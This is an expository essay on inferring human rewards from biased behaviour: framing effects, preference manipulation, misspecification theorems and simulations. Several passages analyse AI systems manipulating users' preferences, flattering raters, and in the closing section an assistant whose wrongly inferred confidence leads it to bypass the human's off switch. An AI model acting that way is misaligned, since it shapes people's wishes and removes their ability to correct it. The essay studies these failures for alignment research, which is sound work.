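A patient, well-informed person could work out the true value of the snack or the cliff. With framing effects, however, people answer the same question differently depending on its wording, and it can be unclear which answer is the mistake.

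*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) reports an experiment in which students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia imagined a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72% chose the sure programme. Another group of 155 chose between the same two programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the sure programme.

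Each wording went to a different group of students, so the experiment didn't show any individual choosing inconsistently. But if the groups were alike, at least half of the students would have chosen the sure programme under one wording and the gamble under the other.

Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and feel each further unit less. Saving 200 lives then feels more than a third as good as saving 600, so people choose the sure gain. Losing 400 feels more than two-thirds as bad as losing 600, so they gamble to avoid the sure loss. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, quotes a typical estimate in which the value of a gain or loss is proportional to its size raised to the power 0.88. If we ignore how people distort probabilities, that estimate makes the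 gamble about 12% less attractive than the sure gain and about 5% less painful than the sure loss.

If the observer treats the students' answers as those of one noisily rational person with a noise level of 1, it infers from the first group that the sure programme is worth 0.94 more than the gamble, and from the second that the sure programme is worth 1.27 less, even though both groups were offered identical outcomes.

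The two numbers aren't enough to determine the true preference. Each is the true value plus a shift that depends on the wording, and the answers give only the difference between the two shifts, which is 2.21. The true value could be 0.94 if only the wording about deaths distorts the answers, −1.27 if only the wording about rescues does, or something else if both do. Tversky and Kahneman say it isn't obvious which preference people should give up in this problem.

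The effect is robust, though smaller than in 1981. Kühberger reports a meta-analysis of more than 40 studies of similar problems in which 63% chose the sure gain and 41% the sure loss, a gap of 22 points compared with 50 in the original. *Online panels in social science research*, which compares survey samples, reports 73.7% and 41.0% for Mechanical Turk workers. In both cases, most people still chose the sure option for gains but not for losses.

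This also happens when lives aren't at stake. Tversky and Kahneman asked people whether they would drive 20 minutes to save $5 on a calculator they were buying with a jacket, for $140 in total. When the calculator cost $15, 68% said they would, compared with 29% when it cost $125. An observer would conclude that the drive costs most people less than $5 in the first case and more than $5 in the second.

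### When the assistant picks the words

The effect of framing on an observer depends on who sets the frame, because the mix of wordings determines which preference the observer infers. If the disease problem is worded in terms of rescues and deaths equally often, 47% of answers favour the sure programme. The observer concludes that people are close to indifferent and attributes the variation to noise, which is wrong for each wording but harmless enough on average. The observer infers a preference for certainty if the rescue wording appears more than 56% of the time, and a preference for gambling if it appears less often than that.

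The way an assistant words its requests for approval can distort what it infers about human preferences. Suppose two copies of an assistant advise the same health officials, but one always reports how many people a plan will save and the other how many will die. After a few hundred questions, each copy is confident about the officials' attitude to risk, but one infers that they avoid risk and the other that they seek it. Neither copy was trying to influence the officials, but each one's wording affected their answers, and it attributed those answers entirely to the officials' preferences.

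Whether the assistant has an incentive to favour one wording depends on how developers build it. An assistant that maximises the human's reward, and believes that wording has no effect on her, has no reason to prefer one template to another. If developers instead train it on her approval, it does have a reason, because wording that wins more approvals scores higher whether or not the plans improve. Describing each option both ways may be an easy remedy. Kühberger cites a study by Druckman in which the sure option read "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die", and the framing effect disappeared.

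A frame affects the answer to one question, but an assistant can also have lasting effects on what people want. An ordinary assistance game leaves these effects out because its θ never changes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, includes them. In its model, θ stands for the person's whole state of mind, including her beliefs and emotions, and the assistant's actions can change it. The same event can then be good according to one state of mind and bad according to another, and somebody has to decide which one to judge it by.

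In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He hates the first exposure, which scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later exposure scores +100. If each step is scored by Bob's state of mind at the time, and leaving him alone scores zero, then converting him gives a higher total from the third step on, reaching 800 after ten steps. Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems that maximise clicks over time come close to this rule. They prove a more general result for cases where a person has two possible states of mind and can't return to the first. If the changed person can yield a higher average score than the original person ever could, then over a long enough period every optimal policy changes the person.

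Planning less far ahead removes that incentive but can create another. In the clickbait example, a misleading headline gets a good reaction immediately but wears down the reader's trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead always chooses it.

If the initial Bob does all the scoring, he is protected if he starts out sceptical. But if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system works to keep him one, even if he later begins to doubt. If the final Bob does all the scoring, the system is free to turn him into someone who approves. Carroll and colleagues think this resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge finished answers, and they interpret flattery by language models in the same way. They compare eight such rules, and each either leaves some incentive for unwanted influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable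 policy.

If an assistant believes θ is fixed and its behaviour changes what a person wants, it treats her new choices as better evidence of what she wanted all along. This is the same problem as with the two templates, except that here the preferences really have changed, and asking the question both ways won't reveal it.

### Taste or error

Risk aversion is a good test of the definition because it can be either an error or a taste. Take someone who chooses to save 200 people for sure in both versions of the disease problem. The gamble she turns down might save all 600, but it also saves 200 on average, so her caution doesn't lower the expected number saved. As Kühberger points out, a preference for the sure option fits ordinary decision theory with a suitable utility function, and it conflicts with the theory only when it flips with the wording. By that standard her caution is a taste,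 and an observer who infers it has learned something true about her.

Two questions from Tversky and Kahneman show how the same caution can become part of an error. In the first, 84% of people preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25% chance of $1,000, and in the second, 87% preferred a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. Either choice alone could reflect a person's tastes. But 73% of people made both, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, which only 3% chose, gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, so it is $10 better whatever happens. When Tversky and Kahneman put the combined gambles side by side, all 86 people they asked took the better one. This is close to a proof of error, because people reject the choice once they see what it amounts to, without being told what to value.

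The same approach doesn't resolve the disease problem. According to Tversky and Kahneman, people who see both versions want their answers to agree but often can't say which one to change. Kühberger doubts that this is an error. He argues that people fill in what the speaker seems to mean rather than taking the words literally. Someone who hears "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" has answered a different question, so she hasn't contradicted herself. If he is right, the observer's mistake is about what she believed the options to be, which makes the case more like the cliff path than the snack.

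Persistent ignorance is also a borderline case. If a walker has never heard of a third path that would suit her best, she will never take it, and an observer who assumes she knows the map will conclude that she dislikes it. She has made no reasoning error, but her ignorance skews her choices the same way every day, so observing her for longer doesn't correct the observer's mistake. For inference, this makes it a systematic bias. It is also the easiest one to correct, by telling her about the path.

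Economists are more cautious about calling present bias an error than the other two, though it looks like the clearest error of the three. Ericson and Laibson prefer the term "present-focused", because "bias" implies that the behaviour is a mistake. They list several explanations that would produce much the same choices. If a promised reward may fall through before it arrives, and nobody knows how likely that is, a sensible person discounts the near future steeply and the far future gently, with no failure of self-control. In other models, a person knows exactly what she wants and finds temptation unpleasant to resist. The sum 10 − 15 leaves out how unpleasant an evening without the snack is for her.

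Even if w = 0.5 is the right explanation, the true value of −5 depends on a choice about whose judgment counts. Ericson and Laibson report that economists commonly take the long-run view and set w to 1, because those preferences are the ones that persist. Others treat the morning self and the evening self as two people and call a change an improvement only if it is good for both. Bernheim and Rangel propose never overruling a choice, which sometimes makes it impossible to rank two outcomes. By that last standard, the morning refusal and the evening acceptance conflict and neither overrules the other, so the snack has no true value that an observer could misjudge.

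Carroll and colleagues run into the same disagreement. One of their eight rules judges everything by a single privileged reward function, as researchers do when they correct for cognitive biases. They don't object to the rule if the right function is chosen, but somebody has to choose it, and optimising for it can still push the person away from it. Their own, more careful rule lets the assistant act only if the person would prefer the result to inaction in every state of mind they could come to have. For Bob, only inaction qualifies. Giving the morning and evening selves a veto each doesn't resolve the snack case either, since the evening self objects if the assistant hides the snack and the morning self objects if the assistant serves it.

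They also note that the numbers in Bob's example could describe a different case. Suppose −100 is a child's first month of violin practice and +100 is every month after she has come to love it. Most people would want the teacher to carry on. So we can't tell from the numbers alone whether a change of preference is a corruption or an education.

Their paper opens with a case that combines all of this. Alice, worried about her health, asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. This could be present bias, in which case the assistant should follow her earlier request, or she could have changed her mind, as she is entitled to. Her morning requests would help to tell the two apart. If she still asks for the ban at breakfast and breaks it only at night, that suggests present bias. But suppose that she stops asking at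 breakfast as well, and that the assistant has spent those weeks soothing her worries because calm users give it better ratings. Her choices would then be consistent at every hour of the day, even though the assistant had partly shaped them.

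## How far a wrong model of the human distorts the inferred reward

The snacker and the walker had strong biases that the observer's model left out entirely. A careful developer could do better, but no model of a person will ever be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly right model gives a nearly right reward. Hong and colleagues point out that learning rewards from behaviour looks unlikely to work if a small error in the model can cause a catastrophic error in the reward. But if better models reliably give better rewards, research on how people decide will be worthwhile.

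Their own answer is mostly optimistic. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, computer scientists at Oxford, reach a much more pessimistic one. Both sides have proofs, which don't contradict each other because they use different measures of error in the reward and different assumptions about which rewards the human can have.

### Measuring the error

The numerical distance between two reward functions is a poor measure of whether they lead to the same choices. Suppose coffee is worth 1 to someone and tea −1. An inferred reward of 100 for coffee and −100 for tea is numerically far off, but an assistant using it would never serve the wrong drink. If the true values are 0.01 and −0.01, inferred values of −0.01 and 0.01 are very close, but an assistant using them would always serve the wrong drink.

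In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) compare rewards by how they rank policies. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and a reward function ranks policies by how much discounted reward they earn on average. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change this ranking, and neither does moving reward between moments, or between the possible outcomes of an action, in amounts that cancel out. Skalse and Abate (2023) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two rewards rank all policies alike only if changes of these kinds turn one into the other.

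The distance measure ignores such changes. It replaces each reward with the smallest equivalent one, scales the two results to the same length, and takes half the distance between them. The measure is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies alike and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. If someone prefers coffee to tea and tea to water by equal amounts, and the assistant infers the same reward with coffee and tea swapped, the distance is 0.5. The worst loss from optimising the wrong reward, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, is small exactly when the distance is small.

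Skalse and Abate call a model of the human robust to a kind of error if every reward an observer could infer lies within a chosen distance of the true one. The test is demanding because one bad case among all possible rewards is enough to fail it.

### What the noisy-rational model tolerates

Any error in the observer's estimate of the noise level, however large, only rescales the inferred reward, as with the coffee orders earlier. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes this rescaling. The distance between the inferred and true rewards is therefore zero.

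In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate prove that if the ranking has to be exactly right, this is the only error the noisy-rational model tolerates. Under a looser standard, where the inferred reward only has to lead to the same best policies as the true one, the model tolerates any human who picks the best action more often than any other action in every situation, whatever the pattern of her mistakes. Someone who takes a harmful snack on 78% of evenings doesn't meet even this condition. The assumption that people are perfectly rational tolerates no error at all.

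The 2024 paper shows that an observer that assumes noisy rationality will infer a reward within a given distance of the human's true reward only if she behaves exactly as a noisily rational person would with a reward that close to it. In the terms of the last section, she acts on V while her true reward is U, and the accuracy of the inferred reward depends on whether V and U rank policies nearly alike. This general rule is precise but not very usable, as Skalse and Abate admit, so they go on to analyze particular errors.

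### A hidden loan

Estimates of people's discount factors vary a good deal, so an assistant will nearly always have them somewhat wrong. Theorem 4 of the 2024 paper states that an observer with the wrong discount factor, however small the error, has no guarantee of inferring a reward within any distance smaller than 0.5 of the true one. The theorem applies whenever actions affect what happens next.

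For example, a woman on her way home from work values going straight home at 5 and stopping at a café on the way at 1. Suppose her reward is changed by adding 950 when she enters the café and subtracting 1,000 when she leaves one step later. If her discount factor is 0.95, losing 1,000 one step later is equivalent to losing 950 now, so the two changes cancel out. If it is 0.94, the later loss is equivalent to only 940 now, so each visit to the café gains her an extra 10.

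| Discount factor | Straight home | Café | Café with the loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.94 | 5 | 1 | 11 |

Suppose her true reward includes no loan and her true discount factor is 0.94, while the observer assumes 0.95. At a noise level of 1, she goes straight home about 98% of the time. Under the observer's assumption, the reward with the loan predicts this exactly as well as the reward without it, so watching her on this route, however often, cannot distinguish the two rewards. If the assistant adopts the reward with the loan and then plans for her with a discount factor of 0.94, it will take her to the café.

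When the error in the discount factor is smaller, a larger loan produces the same profit. If the observer assumes 0.95 and the truth is 0.9499, a loan of 95,000 with a repayment of 100,000 still produces a profit of 10. Because the mathematics doesn't limit the size of the loan, even a very small error is unsafe.

An assistant that also plans with 0.95 would avoid this trap, because the loan is worthless at that discount factor. But the same kind of error can arise from her real reward. Suppose visiting the café means paying 940 and getting 1,000 back one step later. With a discount factor of 0.94, she is indifferent to this deal, so her behaviour doesn't reveal it. At 0.95, the deal is worth 10, and she should stop at the café. The theorem's figure of 0.5 comes from this second case. She would behave the same way if her whole reward were this deal or its exact opposite. At 0.95, those two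 rewards are a distance of 1 apart, so any single reward the observer infers must be at least 0.5 away from one of them.

The second case is less contrived than the first. Someone with a discount factor of 0.95 will pay up to 5.3% interest per step, and someone with a discount factor of 0.94 will pay up to 6.4%. The difference is negligible for a cup of coffee, but it can decide whether a large investment is worth making.

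### Preferences that reverse

A discount factor that is slightly too low is about the mildest form of impatience. The 2024 paper left open whether a similar result holds for hyperbolic discounting, in which people discount steeply over the near future and gently over the far future. This fits human behaviour better than a constant discount factor does. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study such people and find a problem that remains even when the observer models the discounting correctly.

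In Skalse and Abate's gym example, buying a membership gives a reward of −1, exercising one step later gives −16, and the benefit a step after that gives 30. The person divides a reward by 1 when it is immediate, by 2 when it is one step away and by 3 when it is two steps away. When she signs up, the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = +1, so she buys the membership. When it is time to exercise, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so she doesn't do it. Constant discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals. As with the snack, the reversal leaves it unclear which choice is best for her, so Skalse and Abate define three models of how she might plan.

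Suppose instead that she likes owning a membership card, which is worth +1 to her, and that exercising costs 1 and does her no good. If she plans at each step by her preferences of that moment, buying is still worth +1 when she signs up and exercising is still worth −1 on the day, so she makes the same choices equally often under both reward functions. Without discounting, exercise is worth +14 under the first reward function and −1 under the second. An observer that knows exactly how she discounts, and watches her at this gym forever, can't tell whether to encourage her to go. If her discount factor were constant and known, her choice on the day would tell the observer which reward function she has, because she would weigh cost and benefit then just as she did when she signed up.

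It might help to watch what she does in other situations, such as whether she would pay now to book a session she can't cancel. But Skalse and Abate conclude that inference from behaviour alone is in general not enough to identify the right policy for someone who discounts in this way.

### A hidden bet

Theorem 5 is the counterpart of Theorem 4 for beliefs about how the world works. If the probabilities the human believes differ at all from those the assistant attributes to her, the distance between the inferred and true rewards is again not guaranteed to be below 0.5. This holds whether the human has a false belief or the assistant is mistaken about what she believes.

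The mechanism here is a bet instead of a loan. Suppose the human believes an action has a 30% chance of success, and we add 700 to the reward for success and subtract 300 from the reward for failure. To her this is a fair bet, since 0.3 × 700 equals 0.7 × 300, and it doesn't change her behaviour. At 31%, the bet is worth 10 each time. Skalse and Abate show that the stakes can be chosen to make the action worth any amount under the other probability, so a difference in the probability for a single action is enough to let one reward favour taking it as often as possible and another favour avoiding it.

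An appendix gives a more visual example. A person walks on a grid whose edges wrap round, as in Pac-Man. She believes the floor is slippery, so she expects a step right to be equally likely to land her one square to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right. In reality, she lands where she aims. The example compares two rewards. The first pays 1 for any move to the right, straight or diagonal, and −1 for any move to the left. The second pays −1 for a straight step right and 2 for a diagonal one, with the signs reversed for moves to the left.

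On a slippery floor, the two rewards are the same on average. A step right averages 1 under the second reward too, because (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1, and steps up or down average zero under both. So she heads right in either case. The real floor is dry, so diagonal moves never happen, and the second reward favors going left. An assistant that knows the floor is dry and is trying to carry her where she would like to go cannot tell which direction that is.

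### Nearly indifferent people

The 2024 paper also covers errors unrelated to discounting or beliefs. Theorem 3 shows that, for every model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to be almost right even if the assumed and actual human always behave almost alike. These models include the noisy-rational model and any smooth model of a biased human, however realistic.

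A person with a noise level of 1 who values coffee 0.01 more than tea orders coffee 50.25% of the time. If she values it 0.01 less than tea, she orders it 49.75% of the time. The two rewards give opposite rankings of the drinks, which is the greatest distance possible, but her behaviour differs by only half a percentage point. An observer would need about 40,000 orders to tell the two rewards apart, and if its model of her is off by half a percentage point, even that many orders won't help.

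A person this close to indifferent loses almost nothing if she gets the wrong drink, and Skalse and Abate say that the example isn't too worrying by itself. They also consider excluding rewards that are very close to zero, but this doesn't help, because we can add the same large bonus to both rewards and cancel it later. This makes the rewards as large as we like without changing the behaviour, and the rankings are still opposite.

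A more practical reason not to dismiss the example is that behaviour reveals rewards only relative to noise. A very erratic person with a noise level of 1,000 also chooses the better option 50.25% of the time when it is worth 10 more to her than the other. The observer's half-point error then makes her lose 10 instead of 0.01.

### Ruling out strange rewards

Theorems 4 and 5 depend on rewards that hardly anyone has, such as one that includes a secret loan taken out on entering a café. The natural reply is to exclude such rewards. Skalse and Abate accept that this could avoid some of their negative results, as long as the restricted set still contains the person's true reward. They also accept that their test allows "gerrymandered" counterexamples, and that a more probabilistic version may suit some purposes better. That version would require the inferred reward to be close to the true one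 for most rewards a person is likely to have.

Some restrictions on the reward help more than others. In the 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate note that if only one transition in the environment carries any reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policy is best, so getting it wrong does no harm. But very few reward functions meet that condition. A more common restriction lets reward depend on the situation and the action but not on the outcome. This rules out direct bets on outcomes, but not loans whose size depends on where the person ends up. The observer must calculate the average repayment from its assumed probabilities, and if those are wrong, the loan no longer cancels out.

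Economists have dealt with the same ambiguity for decades, because they too infer what people value from sequences of choices. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) attributes it to the model rather than to any one estimation method, and credits the result partly to a 2002 paper by Magnac and Thesmar. The usual remedy is a normalisation, an extra assumption that picks one reward out of the many that fit. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a recent version, in which behaviour determines the reward exactly if we know some policy whose expected reward is zero in every situation. This assumption rules out the café loan, because if going home is worth zero from anywhere, including the café, then leaving the café can't carry a penalty of 1,000.

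With the loans gone, a small error in the discount factor can have a proportionately small effect. Suppose a plan costs 90 now and pays 100 one step later, and she discounts by 0.94, so the plan is worth 4 to her. An observer knows the payoff is 100 and knows from her choices that the plan is worth 4. If it assumes a discount factor of 0.95, it will infer a cost of 91, which is off by 1.

The normalisation has to be true, though. Going home may be worth less when the heating is broken, and the observer will then attribute the difference to the wrong thing. Even a true normalisation doesn't correct the model of the human. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) observes that if people don't decide in the way the model assumes, the method still yields a well-defined reward, but it may not be the person's own. Lazzati and Metelli's proposal in *Robustness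 in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) has the same limit. They keep all the rewards that fit the data and choose whatever does best under the worst of them. That protects the person against ambiguity, but if the model of her is wrong, her true reward may not be among those that fit.

### A bound on the damage

Hong and colleagues measure both kinds of error differently. They describe the reward by a list of numbers, θ, and measure the error in it as the squared distance between the true and the inferred θ. They assume that a single θ fits the data best, which excludes the case of the hidden loans. They measure the error in the model of the human with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts events that follow another. It is zero when the model assigns the correct probabilities to her choices.

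A model of the human can be almost exactly right and still lead to a badly wrong inferred reward. When actions vary continuously, as with steering, then for any model, any set of observations and any tolerance, there is a possible human who stays within that tolerance of the model in every situation and for every reward, but whose true reward parameter θ is far from the inferred one. Suppose a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and θ determines whether she prefers high or low numbers. The observer sees her pick 1 and infers that θ is near 1. In fact θ is near 0, and she has a bias that multiplies the weight of a narrow range of numbers around her pick by a billion, but only if θ is below 0.001. Making the range narrower brings her as close to the observer's model as we want.

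Hong and colleagues don't think this will happen in practice. The construction puts the bias exactly on the actions the observer happened to see, while actions right next to them remain unlikely.

Their main theorem excludes such people by assuming that both the real and the assumed human are "strongly log-concave". This means that the logarithm of the probability of any action, as a function of θ, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Roughly, once an action has started to become less attractive as θ rises, it can't become more attractive again. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better will never turn her towards vanilla. Under this assumption,

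average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

where the second average is over the situations that the person actually gets into, at her true θ.

Suppose a drinker values coffee 1 more than tea, and the observer knows that her noise level is 1. The observer expects her to order coffee 73% of the time, but she has a mild bias towards coffee and orders it 80% of the time. The divergence is about 0.013. If θ can be anywhere from −2 to 2, c is about 0.08, so the squared error is at most about 0.33 and the error itself at most 0.58. The observer will infer 1.39, an error of 0.39, which is about two-thirds of the bound. The bound is linear in the divergence, but it limits the squared error, so a model with a hundredth of the divergence reduces the guaranteed error only to a tenth.

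Hong and colleagues also calculate how much divergence particular biases can cause. For a wrong discount factor the limit is

2 × (number of actions) × (largest possible reward) × (difference in discount factors) / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

where γ₁ and γ₂ are the two discount factors. False beliefs about probabilities have a similar formula. Both limits shrink to zero as the bias does, which seems to contradict Skalse and Abate until we put numbers in. With two actions, rewards no larger than 1, and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.94, the limit comes to about 13. For comparison, the snacker whom the observer expected to say yes 8% of the time, and who said yes 78% of the time, shows a divergence of only about 1.5. The formula is correct, but for patient people it promises very little. It also grows with the largest possible reward, so if we allow rewards of 1,000, as in the café loan, it rises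 to about 13,000. The guarantee disappears in the same place where Skalse and Abate find their counterexamples.

### Gridworlds, a lunar lander and ten people

Hong and colleagues ran simulations to see what happens short of the worst case. In the first set, a person crosses an 8 × 4 grid towards a goal worth 3, past lava, which ends the trip with no reward. A nearer stopping point is worth 1. She goes astray on 30% of her moves. The observer knows everything except the value of the goal, which it estimates on a scale from 1 to 4. The simulated person has one of two biases: she underestimates how often she will slip, or her discount factor is too low. The first bias sends her on the dangerous route to the goal, and the second makes her settle for the nearer stop. In all three layouts, the error in the inferred value rose with the divergence, at most in proportion to it.

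The second set used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer where the pad was from how the player flew. One simulated player misjudged how strongly the engines pushed sideways, and another hadn't finished learning the game. Small divergences again went with small errors.

Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off to one side. An observer that assumed near-perfect play therefore inferred the wrong location for the pad. The researchers then gave the observer a series of more accurate models of the players by mixing near-perfect play with the imitation policy in different proportions. The estimate improved as the share of the imitation policy increased,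 with no sign that a slightly wrong model produced a terrible estimate.

These results are encouraging, but they come from a narrow case. In every experiment the observer had to infer a single number whose meaning it already knew, which left no room for a hidden loan or bet. The series of models in the human experiment also ended, by design, at the exact policy that generated the data, which nobody will have for a real person.

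### The objections on each side

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make three objections to this work. First, distance between parameters is the wrong measure, because two rewards with nearly the same parameters can make opposite behaviour optimal. Second, the work assumes a single best-fitting reward, but most real problems have many. Third, strong log-concavity is an opaque condition that Hong and colleagues leave mostly unexamined.

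The last criticism is a little harsh, because Hong and colleagues offer an intuition for the condition, test its consequences, and publish a counterexample to it. In the counterexample, a sensible, unbiased person at the centre of a 3 × 3 grid goes up when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Her behaviour violates the condition because the action loses its appeal and then regains it as θ increases. They warn that anyone who relies on the bound where the condition fails could get catastrophically bad results without knowing it, but they don't say how common such cases are.

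They also admit that parameter distance is a compromise. They would have liked to measure how well an assistant performs with the inferred reward, but inferred rewards are meant for use in new environments, and some environments will magnify any small error. Skalse and Abate likewise find, in the long version of their paper, that ambiguity in the reward is harmless for the standard models as long as the assistant stays in the environment where it learned, but that nobody can guarantee safe transfer to a new one, even with a perfect model of the human.

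Hong and colleagues qualify their own negative result by noting that a worst case over all possible rewards may tell us little about the rewards people have. Their paper predates Skalse and Abate's Theorems 4 and 5, but the same objection applies to those theorems. In 2023 Skalse and Abate themselves thought that two nearly equal discount factors would "presumably" lead to similar policies. The later theorems show that this can fail, but not that it usually does. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites both groups as evidence that reward inference is brittle, which is a fair reading of Skalse and Abate but a selective reading of Hong and colleagues.

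Neither side establishes how large the errors are when both the human's bias and the range of possible rewards are ordinary, which is what a developer most needs to know.

### Eight biases and sixty-four rewards

*Human irrationality* has the most direct evidence on that. Its simulated humans plan with the Bellman equation, the standard recipe for acting well over time. The value of a situation is the value of the best available action, and an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads, averaged over the possible outcomes. Each bias is a change to one part of the equation:

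| Part of the equation | Bias | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best action | Noise | Picks better actions more often, but not always |
| Probabilities of outcomes | Illusion of control, optimism or pessimism | Misjudges how random the world is, or how kind |
| Size of the reward | Prospect bias | Feels each further unit less, and weighs losses differently from gains |
| Adding up rewards over time | Extremal | Judges an experience by its peak instead of its total |
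| Discounting | Three kinds of short-sightedness | Discounts too heavily, looks only a few steps ahead, or discounts hyperbolically |

The main experiment used 20 randomly generated environments, each with ten situations and two actions. Three situations carried rewards, each with four possible sizes, giving 64 candidate reward functions. The observer watched 3, 15 or 30 steps and calculated the exact probability of each candidate. Its score was the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true one, so lower is better. Because the humans were simulated, the researchers knew the true reward, which with real people they would have had to infer using the assumptions they wanted to test.

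An observer that mistakes bias for noise can score worse than one that ignores the human's behaviour. Giving all 64 candidate rewards equal probability scores about 4.2, while an observer that becomes confident in the wrong reward and leaves the true one a probability of 0.1% scores 6.9. This kind of mistake can arise in a small grid with icy squares. A human who looks at most four steps ahead walks to a modest reward nearby because she can't see the larger one further off. The observer assumes she saw both and concludes that the far reward can't be much better than the near one.

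This result bears on the dispute over worst cases, because common biases made the observer worse than useless even though the 64 candidates included only three rewards of a few sizes and no hidden loans or bets. Hong and colleagues' bound doesn't prevent this. The error it allows grows with the divergence, and a human who plans four steps ahead can diverge a long way from one who plans without limit.

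In the same paper, an observer that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better in many cases than one that assumed noise. The observer didn't always need the exact type either. When it mistook a human who looked only a few steps ahead for one who discounted too heavily, or the reverse, its inference was clearly better than under the assumption of noise. On average, then, a wrong parameter seems to be far less damaging than Theorem 4 allows.

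An observer with exactly the right model of the human can learn more about her reward because of a bias, as it could from random slips in the coffee orders. In the random environments, every type of bias except prospect bias had at least one strength at which the human revealed more about her reward than a rational human did. The gap grew as the observer saw more steps, and optimism revealed the most.

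A driving simulation shows how a short-sighted human can reveal more about her reward than a far-sighted one. A driver wants to merge into a lane between two slower cars while keeping up her speed, and the observer has to infer which of four weights she puts on speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way whatever the weight, so the observer learns almost nothing from her behaviour and gives the true weight a probability of about 25%, no better than guessing. A driver who plans only three steps ahead swerves off the road to overtake if she cares enough about speed, and merges normally if she cares less. This difference raises the typical probability of the true weight to about 50%.

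A bias can make behaviour more informative by making it depend more on what the person wants. The paper suggests teaching people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. It also says that an approximate model of the bias gives better reward inference than treating the bias as noise, but that learning more than one could from a rational human requires a precise model.

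## From a wrongly inferred reward to an ignored off switch

A wrongly inferred reward would do less harm if the human could always stop the assistant from acting on it. The off switch exists for that purpose, and in an assistance game the assistant leaves the switch alone because it is unsure what she wants. The objection is that a systematic bias can corrupt the reward and remove the uncertainty at the same time. In steps, it runs:

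1. The assistant learns what the human wants from choices that a systematic bias affects.
2. Its model of the human leaves the bias out.
3. As the choices accumulate, it becomes confident in a wrong reward.
4. Its confidence removes its reason to defer.
5. It therefore overrides her when she is right to stop it.

The snack example can be made to satisfy all five, so what the argument describes can happen. How often it would happen depends on how easily each step fails.

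### Ten evenings

In that example, the snack's true value to the woman is −5, but present bias makes it look worth −2.5 in the morning and +2.5 in the evening. Suppose an assistant observes her only in the evenings. It assumes she is noisy-rational, with her actual noise level of 2, and infers that the snack is worth +2.5 to her. Each morning it can either order a snack for that evening or show her the order first and let her cancel.

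By the boundary on β from the off-switch game, an assistant with a normal belief asks only while its variance σ² is above 2 × β × |μ|, which here is 2 × 2 × 2.5 = 10. The variance falls with every evening it watches. If π is the probability that she says yes, one answer adds about π(1 − π)/β² to the precision of the estimate, which is one divided by the variance. (This is how sharply the logarithm of the noisy-rational formula curves as the snack's value changes, and it is the same for a yes and a no.) After n evenings, then,

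σ² ≈ β² / (n·π(1 − π))

At a value of 2.5, π is 0.78 and π(1 − π) is 0.173, so the variance is about 23/n. It falls below 10 after three evenings and to about 2.3 after ten.

The approximation is rough for so few evenings, because the belief is still lopsided. But if the assistant starts with no leaning, we can calculate the answer exactly. Suppose she ate the snack on eight evenings out of ten. The assistant's estimate then has a mean of 3.2 and a variance of 3.1, and its deference incentive Δ is −0.44. In general, once the assistant has seen at least one answer of each kind, it prefers ordering to asking as soon as the yeses outnumber the noes by two. Her answer at the switch is one more observation like the others. If she said no, the count would go from eight against two to eight against three, which still favours the snack, so the assistant gains nothing by waiting for her answer.

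The assistant estimates that asking would make her worse off, because it expects her to cancel one order in five, mostly by mistake. So it orders without asking. If it had asked in the morning, she would have cancelled 78% of the time, and her average result would have been −1.1 instead of −5.

### Where the argument can fail

The assistant went wrong partly because it saw only evenings. If it had kept showing her the order in the mornings, it would have collected mostly noes. With a lead of six yeses after ten evenings, it would take about nine mornings of answers to bring the lead back to one, where the assistant no longer prefers ordering to asking. After a hundred evenings it would take nearly a hundred mornings. But an assistant that has stopped asking doesn't collect the morning answers that would correct it. She can still complain without being asked, but under this model one complaint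 counts for no more as evidence than one evening.

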